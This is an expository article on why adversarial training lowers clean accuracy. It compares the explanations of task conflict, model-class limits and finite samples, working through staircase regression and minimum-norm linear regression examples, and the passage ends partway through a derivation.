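# Robustness–accuracy trade-offs caused by finite training samples

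## What adversarial training costs, and three explanations for the cost

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small changes to an input do not change the model's output. It is used mainly in image classification, where a model (usually a neural network) assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier can be highly accurate and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool in this way, but the classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than one trained without it.

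Researchers disagree about what causes those extra mistakes. If the cause is too little training data, the mistakes should become rarer as the training set grows. If the task itself makes robustness and accuracy conflict, or if the models are too limited to achieve both, no amount of data will remove them.

### Two kinds of error and the min–max objective

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f a model. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is. In classification the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer; in regression, where y is a number, it is the squared difference. The standard error of f is its expected loss on new, unaltered inputs from the same distribution as the training data:

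Std(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

A definition of robustness also has to fix which alterations count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start from a perturbation set, here written T(x), which contains every altered version of x that an attacker (the "adversary") may put in its place. Usually T(x) holds all inputs within some distance ε of x, and ε is the perturbation radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, so a radius of 8/255 lets the adversary shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The robust error is the expected loss when the adversary always makes the worst allowed change:

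Rob(f) = E[ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Since T(x) includes x itself, the robust error is never below the standard error.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has standard error 0, but every input lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so the adversary can push it across a boundary, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that answers +1 everywhere is wrong on half of the inputs, and no perturbation changes its answer, so its standard and robust errors are both 1/2.

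Standard training picks, from a model class F (all the functions that a given architecture can represent), the one with the lowest average loss on the n training pairs. Adversarial training puts the worst-case loss in its place:

min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ)

To train neural networks, Mądry and colleagues alternate between the two halves of this problem for each batch of images. To approximate the inner maximum, they change the pixels of each image in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and move the image back into T(x) whenever a step takes it outside. For the outer minimum, they adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

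The clean-accuracy cost is the standard error of the adversarially trained model minus that of a standardly trained model given the same data. ("Clean accuracy" is one minus the standard error.) *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with standard models and found that their mean clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture instead of the identical one. Public leaderboards also include robust models trained on extra data, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of the cost at equal data.

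### Accuracy and robustness in conflict

In the striped example, no classifier does well on both errors, and more data would not help because the stripes are already fully known. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less artificial case. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where d is large and η is small.

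For example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the average of all of them has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99.9% of the time. An adversary with ℓ∞ radius 2η = 0.08 can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of the average to −0.04y, and the same classifier is then wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a shift of 0.08 is too small to change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary.

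Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error s has robust accuracy of at most 19s in this setting, so 99% clean accuracy means at most 19% robust accuracy. They also show that, for a common type of linear classifier, minimising the adversarial loss over the whole distribution leads to the 95% solution. Clean accuracy is then about five points lower even with infinite data, which makes the trade-off irreducible.

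Both examples depend on perturbations that alter what the right answer is. In the stripes, a step of 0.1 turns an input whose correct label is −1 into one whose correct label is +1. In the other case, the adversary makes a typical member of one class look, in its weak features, like a typical member of the other. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, work instead with consistent perturbations, which leave the distribution of the correct label unchanged:

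P(y | x′) = P(y | x) for every x′ in T(x)

Under this condition the conflict cannot arise. Let f* be the predictor that gives, at each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss there. That answer depends on x only through P(y | x), so f* gives the same answer everywhere in T(x). The adversary therefore cannot increase the loss, and Rob(f*) = Std(f*). No predictor has a lower standard error than f*, and every predictor's robust error is at least its standard error, so f* minimizes both. In a version of the striped example where inputs stay within 0.01 of the middle of their stripe and the adversary's radius is 0.02, the classifier that follows the stripes has zero standard and robust error.

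Whether the perturbations in image experiments are consistent is partly an empirical question. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that researchers choose perturbations people can't perceive, so a human viewer is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and doubted it, since people score below machine models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit brittle features that people ignore. Their objection is fair, because a robust viewer who makes a few more mistakes than the best network does not prove that robustness requires no loss of accuracy.

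Distances between images provide better evidence. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured four image datasets and found that images with different labels are more than twice the usual perturbation radius apart, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. They also proved that when classes are separated this way, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Their measurements cover only finite samples, so the underlying distribution could still contain rare pairs that are closer together.

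### A model class that is too simple

An accurate robust predictor may exist but lie outside the class F that training searches. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives several such tasks. In the simplest, each of d coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. For large d, the sign of the coordinates' sum is almost always y. An adversary with ℓ∞ radius 1/2 can defeat this rule because the sum is on average only 0.02d on the correct side of zero, and the adversary can move it by d/2.

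Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier (one that takes the sign of a weighted sum) has a robust error above a fixed level, whatever its weights and however large d is. If the weights are all 0 or 1, using more coordinates lowers the standard error but gives the adversary more to shift. A slightly richer classifier that rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding has a robust error close to zero, because the rounding undoes every allowed perturbation. Adversarial training over linear classifiers raises the standard error even with infinite data, although the perturbations never change the correct label here.

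Rounding is a small change, but Nakkiran shows that robustness can require a much larger one. In another construction, one fragile coordinate reveals the label, and a classifier that cannot use it needs time exponential in the number of coordinates.

Some experiments support this explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images correctly. But Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report an adversarially trained network that classified every training image correctly even under attack, and still lost accuracy on new images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, reach a similar conclusion for architectures whose design guarantees a degree of robustness, which can also fit the training set robustly. These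 results don't fully rule out limited capacity as the cause, because a class of functions that can fit 50,000 training images and their perturbations need not contain one that is accurate and robust on all images. However, a gross lack of capacity would have prevented the networks from fitting the training set robustly.

### Too few training points

If the task permits both accuracy and robustness and the model class is rich enough, the loss of accuracy must arise in generalizing from the training set to new data. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019. They argue that fitting perturbed copies of the training inputs can require a more complicated function than fitting the original points, and that a small sample leaves such a function poorly determined away from the data. The explanation is not obvious, because a consistent perturbation comes with a correct label, so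 adversarial training gives the model additional true information, which one would expect to help. The claim concerns standard error and is separate from the finding that low robust error also takes more samples.

Yang and colleagues also found that robust training methods left larger gaps between training and test accuracy than standard training did. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting, raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training on photographs of house numbers from 91.7% to 93.1%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.7%. With dropout, the adversarially trained network was no more accurate on its training images than on new ones, so the remaining shortfall was present on the training set too. Overfitting caused part of the accuracy loss in that experiment, but apparently not all of it.

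Three ideas from learning theory help explain how correct extra data can do harm. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than the training data can determine, as large neural networks typically do. Such a model can usually interpolate, meaning that it fits every training point exactly.

Many different functions then fit the data equally well, so the inductive bias of the training procedure has to select one. In linear regression, a common choice is the minimum-norm interpolant, the parameter vector of smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit. Suppose the only training point is x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit it, and the minimum-norm rule selects (1, 1). If the true coefficients are (2, 0), the prediction for the input (1, 0) is 1 instead of 2. Perturbed copies of the training data add constraints that shrink the set of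 functions that fit. But if more than one remains, the inductive bias still selects among them, and it may select a worse function than it did from the larger set.

### What each explanation predicts as the data grow

Each explanation implies something about the clean-accuracy cost when the number of training points n increases without limit and everything else stays fixed.

| Explanation | Cost with unlimited data | What would remove it |
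|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness conflict in the task | Stays above zero | A smaller or different perturbation set |
| The model class is too simple | Stays above zero | A richer model class |
| The training set is too small | Falls to zero | More data, or other information that stands in for it |

A loss of accuracy that vanishes as the training set grows is a finite-sample trade-off. In a mathematical model, one can often compute the limit. With real images, data is limited, and a gap that shrinks over the available range of sample sizes might be approaching zero or, say, two percentage points. More than one explanation can also be true at once, with part of the loss shrinking as data is added and part of it remaining.

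Early experiments disagreed about how the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy changes with more data. Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of increasing size. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, but reduced it as the subsets grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial and standard training narrowed with more data on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, they found that adversarial training gave lower test error than standard training, and that the two methods converged as data increased. They attributed the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialisation, which let their networks optimise better. If so, at least one of the early curves reflected the difficulty of training the network as well as the amount of data.

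Even without such difficulties, the path to the limit need not be smooth. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the training set or the model grows. For linear regression without regularisation on noisy data, the peak comes where δ = n/p, the ratio of training points to parameters, is close to 1. There is then almost no choice among models that fit the data exactly, and fitting the noise can require very large coefficients. With far fewer points, many models fit exactly, and the minimum-norm rule can find one with small coefficients. With far more points, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out. Adding data can therefore raise the standard error of either training method over some range of sample sizes. If the two methods peak at different values of δ, the gap between them can also widen over some range, even when it eventually closes.

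## Staircase regression: an accurate and robust function learned badly from few samples

In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem, with one number as input and one as output, in which the best function is known exactly. With photographs, nobody knows the best possible classifier, so it is hard to tell why a trained one falls short. The best function in the regression problem is fully robust and the model class contains it, but adversarial training still raises the standard error when the sample is small.

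### The construction

The correct function is a staircase with s stairs, one at each of the integers 0, 1, …, s − 1. Each input starts from a randomly chosen integer i in this range. The input equals i with a high probability 1 − q, and equals i − ε or i + ε with probability q/2 each, where ε is less than 1/2. Each of the first five integers is about twenty times as likely as each later one, so with ten stairs, the last five make up only about 5% of the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues chose these weights to exaggerate the difference between the two training methods on small samples.

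The output is the rounded input times a slope m, plus normally distributed noise v with standard deviation σ:

y = f*(x) + v, where f*(x) = m · round(x)

The main case has m = 1. If ε = 0.25, the inputs 2.75, 3 and 3.25 all have an expected output of 3. The adversary may replace any of them with either of the others, so the perturbation set is

T(x) = { round(x) − ε, round(x), round(x) + ε }

These perturbations are consistent because the output has the same distribution at all three inputs. The perturbation sets do not overlap, so a function can be constant within each set and still rise from one to the next. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, the sets overlap, so a function that is constant on each set must be constant everywhere.

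The model class consists of cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. Two pieces can meet at every possible input, which makes the class flexible enough to take the correct value at all of them. The two estimators are

standard: min over f of Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

robust: min over f of Σᵢ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of (f(x′) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The integral is a smoothness penalty. The second derivative f″ measures how quickly the slope changes, so any straight line has zero penalty, however steep. A staircase has a large penalty because its slope changes at both ends of every stair. The constant λ sets the weight of smoothness relative to fitting the data. With unlimited data, both estimators converge to the staircase, so any extra error from adversarial training is a finite-sample effect.

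### Why one method finds a line and the other finds steps

Nearly all the training inputs are integers, where the staircase matches the line y = x. Standard training can therefore fit the data to within the noise using a straight line, which has zero smoothness penalty. The line is off by ε only at the rare inputs i − ε and i + ε. This adds qε² to the expected squared error, which is about 0.006 if q = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. The line also continues upward at the correct slope, so it is accurate on later stairs that the sample doesn't include.

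The adversarial loss of the same line is much higher. At every training point, the adversary can shift the input by ε in the direction that increases the line's error, which raises the loss from r² to (|r| + ε)², where r is the error before the shift. To reduce this loss, the curve has to be level around each observed stair and climb steeply between stairs. A very large λ would flatten either estimator into a straight line, but if λ is small enough for the curve to fit the perturbed points, the curve has steps.

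The fitted steps are correct where there are training points. The errors occur in regions without them, where only the smoothness penalty determines the curve. Beyond the last training point, the smoothest continuation is a straight line with the slope the curve already has. The standard estimator therefore keeps rising with the staircase, while the robust estimator, which has just levelled off, stays flat.

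A noise-free version that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2020 makes this easy to calculate. Stair i has two possible inputs, i and i + ε, both with output i. Suppose there are ten stairs, ε = 0.5, and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The smoothest curve through these five points is the line y = x, which correctly predicts 9 at x = 9.

Adding one correct training point, with input 4.5 and output 4, forces the curve to pass through the same height at x = 4 and x = 4.5. It therefore bends over, falls by about 0.18 per unit beyond the last point, and predicts about 3.2 at x = 9. If all five stairs receive their second point, the curve falls by about 0.73 per unit and predicts roughly 0.7 at x = 9. Every label is correct, and each extra point makes the curve more accurate on its own stair.

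Raghunathan and colleagues tested the effect of adding each possible point to these five. Adding another integer left the error unchanged because the line already passed through it. Adding 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raised the error sharply by turning the curve away from the correct direction, and points near the edge of the data raised it most.

More data fixes the problem because the fitted curve no longer has to extrapolate. In the original version with ten stairs, a sample of 40 points has about a two-in-three chance of missing any particular one of the five rare stairs. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the robust curve fitted to 40 points has steps and generalises poorly. A sample of 25,000 contains roughly 240 points from each rare stair, so the robust curve comes close to the true staircase.

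### Why the optimiser is not to blame

Staircase regression avoids two problems that can make an adversarially trained neural network do badly. The network's loss has many local minima, and the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate, so the training algorithm may fail to find a good solution.

A spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so its value at any input is linear in the weights. The squared error at that input is therefore convex in the weights, meaning that its graph never curves downward and has no separate valleys. The adversary picks whichever of three inputs gives the largest error, and the maximum of several convex functions is also convex. The smoothness penalty is convex too, so the training objective, which is a sum of these terms, is convex.

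Because the problem is convex, every local minimum is global, and standard software can compute it. The adversary's maximum is also exact, because there are only three values to compare. The extra error therefore comes from the true minimiser of the robust objective, and a better optimiser would return the same curve. This shows that the accuracy loss can occur without any optimisation failure, although optimisation may still contribute to the loss in neural networks.

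### How the gap changes with sample size

A badly chosen λ could put either method at a disadvantage. At each sample size, Raghunathan and colleagues tried a grid of values for each estimator separately and kept the one with the lowest error on unaltered test inputs. The robust estimator therefore used the λ that made it most accurate on those inputs, even if another value would have made it more robust. Someone with only 40 data points could not tune λ this well, because the procedure uses test data to choose it.

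With few samples, the robust estimator had a higher standard error than the standard estimator, by on the order of 0.01. The gap shrank as the sample grew and eventually reversed. At n = 25,000, both estimators had low error, and the robust one was more accurate.

The reversal occurs because the robust objective supplies information about outputs between the integers with every observation. An observation at the integer 3 gives the standard estimator no direct information about the output at 3 + ε, so it can learn that the function has steps only from the rare inputs between the integers. On small samples, the harm from extrapolation outweighs the benefit of the extra information, but once the sample covers all the stairs, only the benefit remains.

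Other measurements from the simulations fit this explanation. The two methods had similar training errors, so the gap came from generalisation. The robust curve had the larger smoothness penalty at every sample size, while the standard curve's penalty began to rise only on larger samples, when it also started to bend into steps. The robust curve also had the lower robust error throughout. On small samples, adversarial training therefore improved robustness but reduced accuracy.

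The effect also appears without training against the worst perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues tried ordinary data augmentation, which adds randomly chosen perturbed copies of the training points, and found a similar increase in standard error on small training sets. Their 2020 paper repeats this without label noise or λ, so neither can be responsible for the increase in that version. Each curve, with or without augmentation, is the smoothest that passes exactly through its training data. Averaged over 25 random training sets at each sample size, from 22 to 1,000 points, augmentation again raised the standard error, and the increase became smaller with more data.

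### A staircase with no slope

If the extra error comes from the complexity of the steps, it should disappear when the robust function is simple. Setting m = 0 tests this while keeping the inputs, the perturbations and the two estimators the same. The correct output is then 0 everywhere, so the best function is a horizontal line, which is perfectly smooth and perfectly robust.

In this case, adversarial training gave the lower standard error at every sample size in the 2019 simulations. The benefit was only on the order of a thousandth, and it shrank as the number of samples grew.

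Adversarial training helps here because the smoothness penalty does not discourage tilted lines, so standard training on a few noisy points often returns a line with the wrong slope. Under the adversarial loss, a line with slope b that misses an observation by r has a loss of (|r| + |b|ε)², which increases with |b| for a given r. This favours the horizontal line, which is correct when m = 0. When m = 1, the loss still favours level pieces, which produces the steps.

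Without noise, adversarial training neither helps nor hurts when m = 0, because it has nothing to correct, but it still hurts when m = 1.

Whether an invariance helps on a small sample therefore depends on the complexity of the function that satisfies it, as measured by the quantity the training method minimises. Raghunathan and colleagues later proved a general version of this for noise-free linear models fitted with minimum norm, which include these splines. For given training points, added points and input distribution, augmentation can raise the standard error by c only if the squared norm of the true parameters exceeds that of the standard fit by at least a fixed multiple of c. A large increase in error thus requires a true function considerably more complex than the one standard training finds, though such a function does not guarantee that augmentation will do harm.

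*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) makes a similar argument outside adversarial training. Overparameterised models use spurious features, which they should not rely on, because these features let them fit the training data with a smaller norm. Removing the features changes the inductive bias and can lower overall accuracy.

### From one dimension to images

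The staircase is an artificial example, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that correct information about perturbed inputs can only improve a model's accuracy on unaltered ones. It does not show how much of the accuracy loss in image classifiers has the same cause.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the design. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a family of staircases in which the ratio of the augmented estimator's standard error to that of the standard estimator grows at least as fast as s², where s is the number of stairs. As s increases, the number of samples grows in proportion, and the upper half of the stairs becomes rarer. If the sample contains none of these upper stairs, the augmented curve continues horizontally from the last sampled stair, and its error increases with every stair above that. Squared error has no upper limit, so a few rare inputs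 can dominate the average. In classification, a mistake on a rare image counts no more than any other mistake, so such extreme ratios are much harder to reach.

The explanation also requires the accurate robust function to be complex by the training method's measure. For splines, the second derivative measures this complexity exactly. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent, so we can't directly check whether a robust image classifier resembles the sloping staircase or the flat one. The staircase example suggests that the gap should narrow with more images, as it does on CIFAR-10, but other finite-sample mechanisms could produce the same trend.

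The staircase example does not capture some behaviour of real classifiers. When Raghunathan and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to a five-hundredth of its size, about 100 images, adversarial training sometimes gave slightly better clean accuracy than standard training, whereas on the sloping staircase it does worse on clean inputs when samples are small. Adversarial training always gave lower robust error on the staircase, but *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that it can lower robust accuracy for some perceptible perturbations and small samples.

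## Minimum-norm linear regression: when extra correct data raises error

In the staircase example, adding correct points made a smooth curve extrapolate badly. Fitting a spline is a case of linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues derived an exact formula for when extra correct points raise the standard error of a noise-free linear model fitted with minimum norm. The formula uses only a few projections, and an example with three coordinates shows how it works.

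### The model and the two estimators

An input x is a vector of p numbers, and its label is y = xᵀθ*, where θ* holds the true parameters. A model with parameters θ makes an error of xᵀθ − xᵀθ* on that input, so its standard error is

L_std(θ) = E[(xᵀθ − xᵀθ*)²] = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

Here Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the population covariance. If Σ is diagonal, the standard error is a sum of the squared parameter errors, each weighted by the mean square of the matching coordinate. The same parameter error therefore adds more to the standard error when its coordinate tends to be large in magnitude.

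The training set has fewer points than there are parameters. Its inputs form the rows of a matrix X_std, and its labels form the vector y_std. The extra points, X_ext and y_ext, are consistent perturbations of the training inputs with their correct labels. The two estimators are

standard: θ̂_std = the shortest θ with X_std θ = y_std

augmented: θ̂_aug = the shortest θ with X_std θ = y_std and X_ext θ = y_ext

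The augmented estimator serves as a proxy for adversarial training. A model with zero worst-case training loss must fit every allowed perturbation of every training point, and the augmented estimator does the same when X_ext contains all of these perturbations.

Take θ* = (1, 0, 1) and a single training point, (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. Let the adversary add or subtract d = (1, 1, −1). Since dᵀθ* = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, this never changes a label, so the perturbed point (1, 1, 0) also has label 1. Any model that fits these two points also fits the other perturbed point, (−1, −1, 2). Let Σ = diag(1, 5, 1), so the second coordinate varies most.

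The training point fixes the third parameter at 1. The minimum-norm solution sets the other two to 0, so θ̂_std = (0, 0, 1). This estimate is wrong only in the first parameter, which is off by 1 and has weight 1, so the standard error is 1.

Fitting the perturbed point requires the first two parameters to add up to 1. The minimum-norm solution splits this amount equally, so θ̂_aug = (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first parameter has halved, but the second parameter, which was correctly 0, is now off by 0.5. The standard error is 1 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.5.

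The robust error depends on the whole distribution of inputs, so suppose they are normally distributed with mean zero. The adversary can add |dᵀθ| to the size of any prediction error, which gives

L_rob(θ) = E[(|xᵀ(θ − θ*)| + |dᵀθ|)²]

For the standard estimator, |dᵀθ| = 1 and the unperturbed error is normal with variance 1. The robust error is therefore 1 + 2√(2/π) + 1, or about 3.6. For the augmented estimator, dᵀθ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so perturbations have no effect and the robust error equals the standard error of 1.5.

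| Computed from the formulas | Standard estimator | Augmented estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
| Standard error, Σ = diag(1, 5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Robust error, Σ = diag(1, 5, 1) | about 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Standard error, Σ = identity | 1 | 0.5 |

Augmentation cuts the robust error by more than half and raises the standard error by half. The true parameters would make both errors zero, so the task itself does not force a trade-off between them.

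### Splitting the error in two

The changes to θ that don't affect the predictions for the training inputs make up the null space of X_std, the set of directions u with X_std u = 0. Let N_std be the projection onto this space, and N_aug the projection onto the null space of the training and extra points together. In the example, N_std keeps the first two coordinates of a vector and sets the third to zero, while N_aug keeps only the component along (1, −1, 0).

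The derivation starts from the error of each estimator. Both θ̂_std and θ* fit the training data exactly, so their difference lies in the null space of X_std. The standard estimator itself has no component there, because removing one would shorten θ without changing the fit. The same argument applies to the augmented estimator, so

θ* − θ̂_std = N_std θ* and θ* − θ̂_aug = N_aug θ*

Next, any direction that has no effect on the larger set of points has no effect on the smaller one either. The null space for the augmented data therefore lies inside the null space for the training data, and the standard estimator's error splits into two perpendicular parts:

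N_std θ* = v + w, where w = N_aug θ* and v = N_std θ* − N_aug θ*

Weighting the errors by Σ gives

L_std(θ̂_std) = (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv + wᵀΣw

L_std(θ̂_aug) = wᵀΣw

and subtracting the second line from the first gives the main theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues:

L_std(θ̂_std) − L_std(θ̂_aug) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The vector v is the part of the parameter error that the extra points remove, and w is the part that remains. The first term, vᵀΣv, is the standard error that v would cause alone. It is never negative, so it favours augmentation.

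The second term can have either sign. The standard estimator's prediction error on an input x is xᵀv + xᵀw, and wᵀΣv is the average product of these two parts. When this average is negative, the parts tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Augmentation removes v, so nothing offsets the error from w. If the lost cancellation outweighs the benefit in the first term, the standard error rises.

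In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0). The two prediction errors are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) and 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which sum to x₁, so the second coordinate cancels. After augmentation only 0.5(x₁ − x₂) remains, and the second coordinate, with its variance of 5, contributes to the error. The first term is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5 and the second is 2 × (0.25 − 1.25) = −2. They add up to −0.5, which equals the original error of 1 minus the augmented error of 1.5.

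Raghunathan and colleagues work out the same two points for general θ* and Σ = diag(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃). When θ₁* + θ₂* is positive, augmentation raises the standard error exactly when

λ₂(θ₁* − 3θ₂*) > λ₁(3θ₁* − θ₂*)

With θ₁* = 1 and θ₂* = 0, this reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁. Multiplying θ* by a constant changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

### Two ways of measuring an error

The extra data raises error because training and testing weight the parameters differently. The minimum-norm rule treats all directions alike, so it splits the required amount equally between the first two parameters, but the standard error weights the second parameter five times as heavily as the first.

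Correct extra data never moves the estimate farther from θ* in ordinary distance. Since v and w are perpendicular, the squared distance falls from ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² to ‖w‖², or from 1 to 0.5 in the example. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured error by this distance in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, and reached a favourable view of label-preserving augmentation. They studied ridge regression, which penalises the length of θ instead of requiring an exact fit. When noise was small enough, an extra point with a new component z reduced the error by an amount proportional to (zᵀθ*)². Their result is compatible with the example because an estimate can move closer to the true parameters while its predictions on typical inputs get worse.

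The mismatch also depends on which inputs are typical. If the second coordinate were always zero at test time, augmentation would lower the standard error in the example from 1 to 0.25. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* gives a similar example, in which two groups of people have the same true parameters, (2, 2, 2), but different Σ. A model with a spurious feature in effect learns (2, 2, −2), and one without it learns (2, 0, 0). Removing the feature therefore raises error for a group whose inputs vary mainly in the second coordinate and lowers it for a group whose inputs vary mainly in the third.

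If training minimised θᵀΣθ instead of the ordinary length of θ, the two measures would agree and extra correct data could not raise error. This requires knowing Σ, which depends only on the inputs and can therefore be estimated from unlabelled data. Robust self-training uses the same fact.

### Three conditions that rule out harm

Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which guarantees that augmentation does not raise the standard error. All three make the term 2wᵀΣv zero.

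The first is that Σ is the identity matrix. The term is then 2wᵀv, which is zero because w and v are perpendicular. In the example, the augmented estimator's standard error becomes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half that of the standard estimator. Any multiple of the identity also works. For any Σ with unequal eigenvalues, Raghunathan and colleagues show how to choose training points, extra points and a θ* for which augmentation raises the standard error.

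The second condition is that the training and extra points together span the whole space. They then determine every direction, so w = 0 and the augmented estimator equals θ*. If the example had a second training point, (0, 1, 0), with label 0, the standard estimator would still be (0, 0, 1), with an error of 1. The augmented estimator would have to set the second parameter to 0 and the first to 1, so its error would be zero. Augmentation therefore raises the error with one training point but eliminates it with two, much as the robust curve overtook the standard one on large staircase samples.

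The third condition, as stated in the paper's main text, is that a single extra point x_ext is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning a vector that Σ scales without turning. The proof in the appendix instead requires N_std x_ext, the part of the point that is new relative to the training data, to be an eigenvector. The vector v points along that part, so if Σ multiplies v by λ, then wᵀΣv = λwᵀv = 0.

An extra point can raise the error even when it is an eigenvector of Σ. Let θ* = (3, −1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 1, 10), with a training point (1, 1, 1) whose label is 3. The extra point (0, −3, 0) has the same label and is an eigenvector of Σ. The standard estimator is (1, 1, 1), with a standard error of 4 + 4 = 8, and the augmented estimator is (2, −1, 2), with a standard error of 1 + 10 = 11. The error rises because the extra point's component orthogonal to the training point, (1, −2, 1), is not an eigenvector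 of Σ.

### Which extra points are safe

Many extra points are harmless without meeting any of these conditions. In the original example, every point (a, b, 1 − a) has label 1, so a consistent perturbation can point in any direction in the plane of the first two coordinates. Only that direction affects the augmented estimator. If (a, b) makes an angle φ with the first axis, the augmented estimator's standard error is

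5 sin²φ − 4 sin⁴φ

The standard estimator's error is 1, so augmentation does not raise the error up to an angle of 30°. Beyond that, the augmented estimator's error rises to a peak of about 1.56 near 52° and returns to 1 at 90°. The point (1, 1, 0) lies at 45°, inside the harmful range.

| Extra point | Angle | Augmented estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0° | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
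| (1, 0.5, 0) | 27° | (0.8, 0.4, 1) | 0.84 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 45° | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 63° | (0.2, 0.4, 1) | 1.44 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 90° | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The point at 90° requires the second parameter to be 0, which it already is, so nothing changes.

Raghunathan and colleagues plot the safe points for a given θ* and find that they form cones containing the eigenvectors of Σ. In the example, one cone surrounds the first axis and the other is just the second axis. The cones widen as the eigenvalues become more equal. If the second coordinate had a variance of 3 instead of 5, the limit would be 45°, and with a variance of 2 every direction would be safe. This agrees with another result in their paper, that no single extra point can raise the standard error if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the standard estimator's parameter error is an eigenvector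 of Σ.

### Local and global directions on the staircase

The staircase fits into this framework after a change of coordinates that turns the smoothness penalty into ordinary squared length. Each direction in parameter space then corresponds to a curve over the range of inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of Σ and found that their curves are waves. The eigenvalues are large for slow waves, which change the overall course of the function, and small for fast waves, which change it only from one input to the next.

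An error in a slow wave therefore raises test error more than an error in a fast wave, just as an error in the second parameter of the example raises it more than an error in the first. A straight line misses the steps, so most of its error lies in fast waves, where it adds little to test error.

To see how extra points affect this balance, Raghunathan and colleagues started with training points at 0 and 1 and looked at one slow and one fast wave. A perturbed point next to a training point, such as 1.5, has components along both waves. To fit it, the minimum-norm rule changes both, which corrects some of the fast-wave error but introduces a new slow-wave error. The integer 5 lies almost entirely along the slow wave, where the line is already correct, so adding it changes almost nothing. This explains why, in the earlier staircase example, only perturbed points made the curve less accurate.

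### How complex the true parameters must be

The complexity condition that Raghunathan and colleagues proved, already mentioned for the staircase, has a short form here. For given training points, extra points and Σ, there is a constant γ > 0 such that

L_std(θ̂_aug) − L_std(θ̂_std) > c implies ‖θ*‖² − ‖θ̂_std‖² > γc

A simpler argument than theirs shows why. The vector θ* is the sum of θ̂_std, v and w, which are mutually perpendicular, so

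‖θ*‖² − ‖θ̂_std‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²

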